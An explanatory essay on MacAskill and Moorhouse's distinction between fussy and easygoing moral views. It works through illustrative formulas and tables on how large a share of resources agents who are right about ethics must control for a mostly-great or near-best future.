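# Fussy views of value and how many people must be right about ethics for a near-best future

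## What a near-best future is and what it means to be right about ethics

A near-best future is one in which a civilization achieves almost all the value it could realistically have achieved. On *easygoing* moral views, many quite different futures come close to the best, while on *fussy* views very few do. If a fussy view is right, a society can be peaceful, rich and free and still miss most of the value it could have achieved. The terms come from 2025 work by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill at Forethought, a research organisation.

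Their work is part of an argument about how to prioritize efforts to improve the long run. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares two approaches: making humanity more likely to survive this century, and making the future better if it does. Suppose, roughly in line with MacAskill's own views, that the chance of survival is 80% and that a surviving civilization would achieve only 10% of the value it could. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of the best achievable value. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would add 72%, thirty-six times as much.

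That 10% estimate depends partly on how many of the people who control the future will be right about ethics and act accordingly. How many would be enough depends on how a moral view adds up value, so the same civilization can be near-best on one view and have almost no value on another.

### Measuring a future by gambles

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* measures the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and a *best feasible future* is 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile when a very well-informed observer ranks all the ways things might go from worst to best, weighting each by its probability. Better futures are imaginable, but the chance of getting one is one in ten thousand.

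Every other future gets its number from a comparison with a gamble. Take some future F, and set it against a lottery that yields a best feasible future with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p. When p is close to 0, F is the better option; when p is close to 1, the lottery is. Somewhere in between the two are equally good, and the p at that point is the value of F:

v(F) = p, where F for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction.

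A future worth 0.5 is therefore as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A future worth 0.9 is as good as a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

The method requires moral views to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. A view must rank any two prospects or call them equal, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. If one outcome lies between two others, some lottery over the outer two must be exactly as good as the one in the middle. Mixing the same third outcome into two options, with the same probability, must not reverse their order. Any ranking that satisfies these axioms has a numerical scale of this kind. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that some reasonable views violate them,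 for instance by leaving certain pairs of futures incomparable, and set those views aside.

Using the scale does not commit anyone to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on the value of its results. A person can think a gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it wrong to impose that risk on everyone else.

A *near-best future*, or eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9 on this scale, and a *mostly-great future* has a value of at least 0.5. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.10 to 0.20. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned readers against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as barren, because its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

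### Common-sense utopia

The standard test case is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call *common-sense utopia*, a society that most people would be delighted to reach. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system, all of them extremely happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and communities. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

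People disagree about how good this future would be. Someone who thinks what matters is that people live the lives they want would consider it at least mostly great. But if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, its value is barely above zero, because it occupies about one star system and leaves the rest of the reachable universe unused.

Intuition favours the higher figure, but less decisively than it first appears. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) offers a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. Its authors' common-sense intuitions are that no future is good enough to justify that gamble. On the scale above, however, refusing it shows only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001. Someone who calls common-sense utopia mostly great must also refuse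 a 50–50 gamble between extinction and the best feasible future, or be indifferent to it. Someone who would refuse even a 60% chance of the best feasible future must place common-sense utopia above 0.6.

### Fussy and easygoing views

A moral view is fussy to the extent that mostly-great futures are improbable by its standards, and easygoing to the extent that they are probable. Moorhouse and MacAskill assess this probability only among futures in which humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to find out what the best outcome is and bring it about. A view counts as fussy if the probability is below about 1%.

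The condition holds effort at today's level so that the definition reflects how wide a range of futures a moral view counts as near-best, rather than how skilfully people pursue one. If billions of people worked out which future was best and devoted themselves to it, a near-best future might be easy to reach even on a view that counts very few futures as near-best.

A future can look wonderful and still fall far short of the best, depending on what wellbeing consists of. A civilization might be full of beings in unbroken bliss who have no knowledge, friendship or autonomy. This could be close to the best future if conscious experience is all that matters, but it would lose nearly everything of value if a good life also requires friendship and achievement. Material abundance would not show which view is right, and the inhabitants would have no complaints to alert anyone to a mistake.

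### Why a narrow target can still be hit

If few futures are mostly great, it does not follow that humanity will probably fail to get one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) illustrates this with powered flight. Almost no way of shaping metal yields a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. Wings also evolved more than once through natural selection, although only a minute fraction of possible genomes code for them. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a related point with a car factory. Almost every arrangement of matter fails to be a working car, but that is no evidence about whether General Motors can build one.

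If value is fussy, reaching a near-best future depends on some process that steers towards it, so we can't predict from fussiness alone whether we will get there. The obvious candidate is deliberate effort by people who know what a near-best future would be, which is why it matters how many of them there are.

The number of people who must be right about ethics might in principle be zero. Very few people in history worked to enrich the whole world, yet it grew vastly richer because trade and cooperation made both sides better off. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that value in general grows the same way. Self-interested people have reason to improve their own lives, but little reason to create other good lives that don't benefit them. They sometimes even have reason to create bad lives, such as those of ill-treated digital servants. Goods that people want only as a means to something else also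 tend to be undersupplied. For example, someone who buys books to become well read will own fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible.

They allow one serious exception. If the value of the future is just total wellbeing, and if having a good experience inclines a person to recognise it as good, then everyone's pursuit of their own good might lead to a near-best future. Even so, existing people might be unable to have the very best experiences without becoming a different kind of being. On a fussy view, then, a civilization in which nobody aims at the good would need an extraordinary coincidence to reach a near-best future.

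A reader in the discussion thread objected to talking about targets at all. The reader compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and thought the sensible course was to improve the ship. That may be good advice for now, especially if society is likely to miss the target either way. But some number of people must still be right about ethics for society to end up anywhere near the best future, so the question of how many remains.

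### Belief, motivation and action

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the phrase *widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence* for a future in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and are moved to act on it. In a shorter summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), they add that these people must also be able to act. An agent who counts as right therefore has accurate enough beliefs, the will to follow them, and the resources to do so.

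MacAskill holds that antirealists can also speak of a "correct" view, though the phrase seems to presuppose moral realism, the position that facts about value hold whatever anyone thinks. For an antirealist, the correct view is the set of preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. The number of people who are right about ethics then becomes the number of agents whose considered values match the antirealist's own, so two antirealists looking at the same civilization may get different totals.

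The essays use a philosophical distinction between two kinds of moral motivation. Suppose a woman helps the poor because she cares about them, and would carry on even if she learned that something else did more good. She is motivated by the good *de re*, meaning that she wants a particular thing that happens to be good. If she would change course on learning this, she is motivated *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever turns out to be good. Someone motivated *de re* could produce as much value as someone motivated *de dicto* if what she cares about happens to be the best use of her resources, but on a fussy view that would take remarkable luck.

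Accurate belief does not guarantee either kind of motivation. Philosophers called externalists hold that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. Internalists hold that the judgement itself brings at least some motivation. *Beyond Existential Risk* applies both positions to an immortal dictator. If externalists are right, the dictator might learn what is valuable and not care. If internalists are right, he might deliberately avoid learning it so that he keeps the preferences he started with.

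Even people with good values may fail to bring about a mostly-great future. Earlier decisions may have made one impossible for later generations, or a majority may ban what a minority rightly values most. People may also commit only a little of what they have. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which could yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. They treat this as weak evidence about how future people who are far richer would behave, and some of the giving no doubt serves mistaken ends. But the estimate shows why we should count an agent with good values only for the resources they actually put to good uses.

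MacAskill and Moorhouse think it "pretty unlikely" that most people will converge in this way. MacAskill's best guess is that, given survival, the future's expected value is 5–10% of the value of the best possible future.

### Number, precision and restraint

The claim that nearly everyone must be right about ethics can mean several things, and a moral view can require one of them without requiring the others.

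The claim that people must be right about ethics for a near-best future may be about number, meaning the share of a civilization's resources that agents who are right must control. The simplest assumption here is that everyone else produces nothing of value and nothing bad.

It may instead be a claim about *precision*, or how exactly right each of those agents must be. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who accept classical utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, but who disagree about which experiences are happiest and what sort of brain or computer produces them with the fewest resources. If one particular arrangement is far better than the rest, this disagreement is enough for each to regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted. *Value-efficiency* is the value that a use of resources produces per unit, as a fraction of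 what the best possible use would produce, and it can be just 0.01 even for an agent who means well and works hard.

Finally, it may be a claim about *restraint*, meaning how completely the agents who are wrong must refrain from doing harm. Someone who fills a galaxy with monuments and someone who fills it with suffering are both wrong about ethics, and both waste the galaxy, but the suffering also counts against whatever good exists elsewhere.

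How many agents are right about ethics is a separate question from how precisely right they are. Imagine a civilization in which every agent acts on the same slightly mistaken theory of happiness, so that only precision is lacking. In a second civilization, 99% of agents are exactly right and the remaining 1% run torture chambers. Whether either civilization is near-best depends on how a view of value combines goods and bads, and a view on which the first is near-best may imply that the second is far from it.

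### Counting by resources

The relevant quantity is an agent's *resource share*, the fraction of all usable resources that the agent controls, not the number of people who are right about ethics. An agent may be a person, a group or an AI system. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that groups might one day divide up space roughly in proportion to their power at the time of settlement. The value of the whole could then fall anywhere from about 0 to 100% of the best, depending on how much of the cosmos goes to those who put it to the best use. If a single agent held 90% of everything, that agent's values would matter more than those of ten billion others combined. An agent that uses half of its share well and spends the rest on trifles contributes only that half.

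An illustrative civilization makes moral views easier to compare. In it, ten billion agents divide 10^22 star systems equally, so each controls a trillion (10^12). Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses a similar model, in which ten billion people have equal shares of $100 trillion, to argue that even weak moral motivation may be enough if people can coordinate their spending.

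The figure of 10^22 is the essays' order-of-magnitude estimate of the stars within reach. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2003), in *A Map of the Universe*, calculated that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, a fifth as many. With their figure, each agent would have 200 billion systems instead of a trillion, and every percentage would stay the same.

| Share of all resources | Agents | Star systems |
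|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 billion | 9 × 10^21 |
| 50% | 5 billion | 5 × 10^21 |
| 1% | 100 million | 10^20 |
| One part in a million | 10,000 | 10^16 |
| One part in ten billion | 1 | 10^12 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a few people with the right values could bargain their way to a good result. The smallest minority they consider is roughly one part in a million. Even a single agent in their model owns the equivalent of five Milky Ways, assuming the Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, with room for a trillion common-sense utopias.

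## When value adds up across resources

On a linear view, one agent's trillion star systems count for as much as any other trillion, whatever happens in the rest of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views separable, meaning that each large parcel of space and time adds its own amount to the total value of the future, independently of the others. Total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of the wellbeing in them, is the standard example. Trade and specialisation may make two neighbouring settlements worth more together than apart, but they assume that these gains even out at large enough scales, so that twice the resources can support twice the value.

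The essay classes linear views as fussy because, on these views, a mostly-great future must use most of the resources within reach, and use them in a very specific way. The requirement on how many people must be right about ethics is fairly mild, but the requirement on how exactly right they must be is much stricter.

### The share that must be right

The essays give no formula for the share, but separability makes it easy to derive one as an illustration. Each agent adds to the value of the future its resource share multiplied by its value-efficiency. Let p be the combined share of the agents who are right, and suppose they make the best possible use of all of it, so that their value-efficiency is 1. Everyone else holds the remaining 1 − p and achieves an average value-efficiency of e. The value of the future is then

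V = p + (1 − p)e.

For V to reach some threshold T, p + (1 − p)e must be at least T. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 − e) ≥ T − e, and so, as long as e is below 1,

p ≥ (T − e)/(1 − e).

The threshold T is 0.5 for a mostly-great future and 0.9 for a near-best one.

| Value-efficiency of everyone else (e) | Share needed for a mostly-great future | Share needed for a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
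| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 86% |
| 0.5 | none | 80% |
| 0.8 | none | 50% |
| 0.9 | none | none |

If everyone else's resources go to waste, agents who are right about ethics need half of all resources for a mostly-great future. Even a near-best future is possible if one billion of the ten billion agents in the illustrative civilization are completely wrong. If the wrong agents achieve 30% of the possible value from their resources, by accident or through half-good intentions, a mostly-great future requires only 2.9 billion agents who are right. A near-best future still requires 8.6 billion, because it can lose at most a tenth of the achievable value and each wrong agent loses 70% of the value of its share.

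One agent who is wrong about ethics lowers V by at most that agent's share of resources. In the illustrative civilization, such an agent wastes at most a trillion star systems, which reduces V by one part in ten billion. This loss is enormous in absolute terms, but it doesn't reduce the value of what other agents do. There is also no tipping point, because each further percentage point of resources that passes to agents who are right adds the same amount of value, whether they started with 5% or 85%.

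V can therefore take any value between 0 and 1, even when everyone else's use of resources is worthless. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) use this to argue against the assumption that futures are either near-best or close to worthless. They expect value to vary continuously if different value systems divide the cosmos and each can defend its territory more easily than rivals can seize it. So a person can accept that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others without accepting that futures come in only two kinds. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also rejects the inference from the first claim to the second.

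The table covers only cases where the others do no harm on balance. If they did as much harm per star system as the best use does good, e would be −1, and the required shares would rise to 75% and 95%, still some way from unanimity.

It also assumes that the best feasible future makes perfect use of all resources. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because the future at the 99.99th percentile might fall well short of perfect use. Suppose that agents who are right hold more than 40% of resources in only one future in ten thousand, and that the rest always goes to waste. The best feasible future then captures 40% of what is physically possible, and a mostly-great future needs only half of that, a 20% share. Fewer agents are needed to reach a given fraction of the best feasible value when everyone's prospects of being right are worse. The calculations below keep the simpler assumption of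 perfect use.

### Unused galaxies

The formula assumes that somebody uses all the resources. Forethought estimates that the affectable universe, the region that a civilization from Earth could ever influence, contains 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use.

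If a civilization uses only a fraction u of what it could reach, its value is u times the value the formula gives. So a mostly-great future must use at least 10 billion galaxies and a near-best one at least 18 billion, even if every agent is exactly right about what to do with them. By this standard, a civilization of wise and kind people who agree to stay at home is no better than one that expands everywhere and wastes all but one star system. On a linear view, being right about ethics therefore includes being right about scale, which is easy to neglect because people who already exist gain little from a larger society.

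On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Critics find this the hardest feature of linear views to accept, and it is one reason to put an upper limit on value. Some views with an upper limit are still linear in practice, because one civilization can make only a tiny difference to the value of a vast universe.

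Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that an agent's share of the reachable stars could be a poor guide to how much value it could produce. Someone with a linear view might care most about a small probability of producing infinite value, about cooperating with distant civilizations that we can never contact, or about bargaining with beings who are running our world as a simulation. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave these possibilities for further work.

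### How exactly right they must be

So far we have assumed that the agents who are right make no mistakes. If they instead reach only value-efficiency a, and everyone else produces nothing of value, then V = p·a, and the share they need is T/a.

| Value-efficiency of agents who are roughly right (a) | Share needed for a mostly-great future | Share needed for a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
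| 0.95 | 53% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 63% | impossible |
| 0.6 | 83% | impossible |
| 0.5 | 100% | impossible |
| below 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

At a = 0.6, agents who are roughly right need 83% of all resources for a mostly-great future. They can't reach a near-best future, however many people share their slightly mistaken view, because the total value would be only 0.6 even if they controlled all resources.

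V depends only on the product of number and exactness, so the two trade off against each other. Perfect use of 90% of resources is worth the same as 90%-efficient use of all of them, and using 95% of resources at 95% efficiency gives a V of just over 0.9. But a civilization could lose exactness more easily than number, because it could lose 99% of the value through a single error in a theory that everyone accepts, whereas a billion people would have to go wrong independently for it to lose a tenth.

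Linear views also make it easy for a nearly correct set of values to lead to a completely wrong use of resources. Suppose an agent correctly values bliss but also values monuments slightly, counting each as worth a tenth of a unit of bliss, and a star system can support either one unit of bliss or twenty monuments. The agent values the twenty monuments at two units, so it uses every star system it owns for monuments. With no diminishing returns, it never has a reason to switch to bliss. If monuments are in fact worthless, its value-efficiency is zero.

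### Are the best uses far better than the rest?

How low *a* is likely to be depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than the ones people would otherwise choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is very large, because value-efficiency probably has a *fat-tailed* distribution, meaning that extreme values are common enough for the top few cases to be many times larger than the typical one. Unlike human height, where nobody is ten times the average, wealth has a fat-tailed distribution, and so do city sizes, the popularity of creative works, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes.

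On a linear view, the argument goes, some arrangement of matter must produce more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best possible future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet whose history spans an epoch, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer that produces one short, simple moment of bliss. Future beings could use the same resources in an astronomical number of other ways. If only a few of these produce at least half as much value as the best one, most civilizations will miss out on most of the value they could have achieved.

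The share of resources that must go to people who are right about ethics depends heavily on the shape of the tail, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Take a million possible uses of a star system, and suppose their values follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The best use is worth about 9.8, so an average use is 51% as good as the best, and agents who chose at random would produce a mostly-great future. Now suppose instead that the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a fairly fat tail. The best use is worth about 116 times the median one, an average use is 1.4% as good as the best, and only about 25 of the million uses are even half as good. A mostly-great future then requires agents who are exactly right to control 49% of resources, because everyone else contributes almost nothing.

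Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples from human life are extreme experiences. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy that love brought him. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, and counting "a few seconds" as five, this makes each second of bliss worth about 63 million seconds of ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that both men were exaggerating. But they add that the two men's brains were remarkably similar compared with the range of minds that might one day exist, so the best possible experiences could be far better than anything a human has felt.

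*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) proposes that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and reports a related survey. In 2019 the researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $1.75 each. Respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, briefly described the most intense of each kind, and rated the experiences on a slider from 0 to 10. They then stated in their own words how many times as intense the top experience was as the second most intense. The researchers removed 13 of the 110 responses as likely bots or careless answers, which left 97 participants aged 21 to 64.

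The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain. If each step down from the most intense experience halved the intensity, an experience six or seven steps down would be about a hundredth as intense. Among the 77 people whose answers about pleasure were clear and consistent enough to interpret, the middle half gave ratios between 1.5 and 3.5, and the highest ratio was 99. For 88% of respondents on pleasure and 86% on pain, the ratio they described was larger than the ratio between their two slider scores, which suggests that people squeeze very intense experiences together at the top of a ten-point scale.

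This is weak support for a claim about the best uses of galaxies. The survey compared only the top two experiences and doesn't show that the same ratio continues down the scale. Many respondents struggled with the numbers, and 13 of those 77 people had scored their second most pleasurable experience above their most pleasurable one. In the researchers' simulations, a fat-tailed distribution matched the answers about pleasure better than a bell curve did. But they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the single answer of 99 set the scale for all the others. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the study a pilot and acknowledge that some people may exaggerate. Gómez-Emilsson's own organisation, the Qualia Research Institute, had also used the pilot to argue for long-tailed pleasure and pain in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, so the paper doesn't independently confirm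 the institute's view.

Even a perfect survey of intensity wouldn't show whether intense minds are value-efficient, because value-efficiency measures value per unit of resources. If a mind that feels a hundred times as much joy also needs a hundred times as much energy and matter, it is no more efficient than an ordinary one. Evolution gives a reason to expect some link between intensity and resource use, at least in animals. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss the objection that strong sensations use energy, so natural selection should have made them only as strong as survival required. Natural selection wouldn't constrain engineers designing new minds, but nobody knows how many resources they would need to produce more intense experiences.

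Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that needs no data about experience. They say that someone who is merely unsure whether value-efficiency has a fat tail should have fat-tailed expectations. A thin-tailed hypothesis gives almost no probability to extreme values, so if it is averaged with a fat-tailed one, nearly all the extreme values in the mixture come from the fat-tailed hypothesis, however little credence that hypothesis gets. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change as an example of the same effect.

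The argument is sound, but it shows only that uncertainty about the tail makes it important to look for better uses. It doesn't show that a civilization which misses them has probably lost nearly everything. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use is twice as good as a typical one and a 10% chance that it is a thousand times as good, with the typical use worth one unit either way. The best use then has an expected value of 101.8 units, and the typical use has about 1% of that. This comparison matters when deciding how much could be gained by finding the best use. Yet there is still a 90% chance that the typical use is half as good as the best, and the fraction of the best that a typical use achieves, averaged over the two possibilities, is about 45%.

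### Free parameters

If the best uses are far better than the rest, agreeing on a moral theory is not enough, because the theory leaves many questions open. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls these *free parameters*. The two classical utilitarians who regard each other's ideal futures as mostly wasted disagree about such parameters. Even if they agree that running the right computation is enough to produce experience, they must choose among a vast range of possible experiences, many of which no human has had or could have while remaining the same person.

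Other moral theories have even more parameters. Someone who thinks wellbeing includes several goods has to say which goods, how much of one makes up for a loss of another, and, if extra amounts of a good matter less and less, exactly what mathematical function describes the decline. People who try to settle such questions by reflection also have to decide how to reflect. They may differ in how much weight they give to intuition against simplicity, which arguments persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from their initial values.

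We can learn little about these choices from our broad agreement today about health, wealth and freedom. Such goods are useful for almost any purpose, so a person who cares only about pleasure and a person who cares only about satisfied preferences will both build hospitals. Their choices will differ once technology lets each of them make exactly what they want. *Convergence and Compromise* compares moral reflection so far to a walk of ten metres. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together, whatever their directions, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will put them far apart.

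The argument is strongest if moral antirealism is true, since nothing would then make one setting of the parameters correct for everyone. One reply is that humans share enough preferences to converge on the same setting. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared preferences are far too weak to single out one setting from such a vast number of possibilities. Agreement that precise would need a cause outside human nature, such as decisive arguments for one view, or something in good experiences that makes whoever has them recognise their value. But such a cause might also work on aliens and AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore find it less plausible than many people do that humans would converge only with one another.

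The effect on p can be severe. Suppose the correct view depends on ten independent yes-or-no questions, and the population splits evenly on each. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so agents who answer all ten correctly hold about 0.1% of resources. If every other set of answers leads to worthless uses, the future is worth 0.001, even though everyone in it is thoughtful and well-meaning. Trade could in principle recover some of the loss, but groups with different linear views gain little from it if hardly any use of a star system is valuable on both views.

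### Do near misses keep their value?

That result depends on the assumption that one wrong answer ruins everything, which people have debated for years as the *fragility of value*. The best-known statement is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He holds that human values have several dimensions, and that there is more than one whose loss alone would leave the future worthless. He writes, "A single blow and all value shatters," but grants that some losses would not have this effect.

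Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part. One lacks boredom and replays a single perfected experience forever. Another wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. The last makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind the examples and finds the closest thing to one in *extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Suppose an agent's values are slightly wrong. In familiar situations, what the agent wants and what is good are mostly correlated. But a very powerful agent searches a far larger space of possibilities, where that correlation may weaken or fail. If it fails completely, we should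 expect a future that is perfect by the agent's standards to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing.

Carlsmith doesn't regard this as conclusive, because it leaves open when and why the correlation would break down. He also repeats a point by Katja Grace, a sceptic about the fragility argument, that Yudkowsky's minds are "slightly different" from ours only in very particular ways. Each lacks an entire ingredient of our values. An agent who values consciousness, novelty and contact with reality, but gives novelty 5% too much weight, has made a different sort of mistake, and the examples give no evidence of how much value it would destroy.

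Mistakes of degree might lose little value, because value that varies smoothly is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose value falls off as the square of the distance from the best design and reaches zero at distance d. A design that misses the peak by a tenth of d then loses only 1% of the value. Small errors would destroy most of the value only if the peak were very narrow compared with the errors people actually make, or if the errors led people to aim for a different peak, as with the agent who chose monuments.

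The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* describes values as reasonably robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and locates the fragility in the initial definition. A commenter adds that a thing can exist in large quantities even though nobody is trying to maximise it, such as the carbon dioxide produced by modern industry. If valuable things can arise in the same way, e is above zero even for agents whose goals leave out something important.

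Carlsmith notes that some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with a life of bliss inside a machine. If Yudkowsky is right that a good future needs novelty and contact with reality, these friends would waste nearly all of a galaxy if given one each. Similarly, classical utilitarians might split into camps devoted to slightly different forms of perfect pleasure, each regarding the others' galaxies as wasted. Anyone who thinks value is so fragile that nearly all non-human goals are worthless has to explain why small differences between humans' values would be harmless. But if we are confident that most humans would use a galaxy well, we already accept that some slightly wrong values would still achieve much of what is possible.

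Opinions differ on how much value resources keep when agents who are wrong about ethics choose how to use them. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* found it intuitive that most lasting changes away from the best outcomes would leave a world less than 10% as good. If that holds for these uses, e is below 0.1, and agents who are right need between 44% and 50% of resources for a mostly-great future. No experiment or survey has measured e, and it can't be inferred from the evidence about intense experiences.

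In the same evenly divided population, the average agent gets five of the ten yes-or-no questions wrong. If each wrong answer removes 10% of the value an agent could have produced, the average agent loses half and the future is only mostly great. If each removes 2%, the average loss is 10% and the future is near-best, even though only one agent in 1,024 has every answer right.

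## When value is a product of many factors

The additive formula combines what different agents do with their resources, but it doesn't specify how to combine the features of any one part of the future. The inhabitants of a galaxy might be happy but unfree, or free but all alike, and a moral view needs a rule for valuing such mixtures. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the right rule may be to multiply the factors. A civilization that did badly on one factor would then lose most of the value it could have had, however well it did on the others.

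A view of value can multiply features together and still add value across resources. Total utilitarianism does both, since total wellbeing is a sum that also equals the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing. On that view, a vast civilization of beings that feel nothing has no value. Whether nearly everyone must be right about ethics therefore depends on whether an agent's failure reduces only the value of that agent's share of resources or also the value of what everyone else does.

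### The toy model

In the model from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a future has N factors, each with a score between 0 (total failure) and 1 (perfection). Its value is the product of the scores:

V = f1 × f2 × … × fN.

Each score is random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely, so the average score on each factor is 0.5. Because the scores are independent, the average value of the future is 0.5 multiplied by itself N times, or 2^−N. With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.03. Each additional factor halves the average value, even though the average score stays at 0.5.

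With three factors, the value is the volume of a box whose sides are the three scores. A box with sides of 0.8 fills only about half of a cube with sides of 1.

When value is a product of several factors, one very low score can make the total low even if the average score is high. The essay gives the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 0.03. Raising that score to 0.9 would multiply the value by thirty, to 0.64, while raising the 0.87 to 1 would increase it by only 15%.

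| Future with five factors | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 |
| Mean | 0.031 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 |

In this model, the essay uses the 99.9th percentile, 0.48, as the value of the best feasible future. Elsewhere it defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which here has a value of 0.64. Under that definition, a mostly-great future needs a value of at least 0.32, which about 0.6% of random draws exceed, and a near-best future needs at least 0.58, which about one draw in 3,800 exceeds.

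The choice of percentile affects whether the view counts as fussy. With the 99.99th percentile, the proportion of mostly-great futures is below the essay's rough limit of 1%, so the view is fussy. With the 99.9th, the proportion would be about 1.6%, slightly too high for the view to count. With ten factors, only about one draw in 1,200 is mostly great, so the view clearly counts as fussy.

The best feasible future also gets worse as the number of factors rises. With ten factors, it has 0.11 of the value of a perfect future. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the essay's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, beyond the point where the scale reaches 1. In the toy model it does, since a perfect future is about 1.6 times as good as the best feasible one with five factors and nine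 times as good with ten.

With five factors, the average draw has about 5% of the value of the best feasible future, which is the bottom of MacAskill's best-guess range of 5–10%. This match isn't evidence for either figure, because Moorhouse and MacAskill chose five factors as an example and offer no data for the assumption that a civilization is as likely to score 0.1 on a factor as 0.9. If scores were instead spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the average value would be 0.59. The model's low average therefore depends on assuming that low scores are common, as well as on multiplying the scores.

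### What the factors might be

The forum summary lists thirteen issues that a future society could get wrong. They are population ethics, the treatment of digital beings, the nature of wellbeing, the allocation of space, trade-offs between happiness and suffering, which goods to ban, similarity and diversity, equality, discount rates, decision theory, whether we live in a simulation, infinite value, and the process of moral reflection. If these were thirteen independent factors of the kind in the toy model, the average future would have a value of 1/8,192.

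Population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, shows why Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is often no safe choice. On the total view, the ideal future might have vast numbers of beings with fairly modest lives, and a small population of very happy people would achieve only a tiny fraction of that future's value. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and subtracts value if it falls below. A future full of happy but very short-lived beings could then be worse than one with no beings at all.

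Society could also give digital beings (minds that run on computers) too few rights or too many. If people own them like other software, these beings may live far worse lives than they could have. If they get full voting rights, their faster-growing population could soon outvote everyone else, and on a view that gives special importance to human values, that might mean losing nearly everything worthwhile.

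An error about discount rates is easier to quantify. Suppose a society values each year after 2100 at 2% less than the year before. All the years after 2300 combined, however many there are, then count for less than 2100 alone. A civilization that planned on this basis could give up millions of years of value for one better year and judge the trade worthwhile.

The essay argues that such flaws are common, because many moral views already find one in the present world. Farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans, who give equal weight to people everywhere, point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. People in a future society might be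 as comfortable with its worst feature as many people today are with these.

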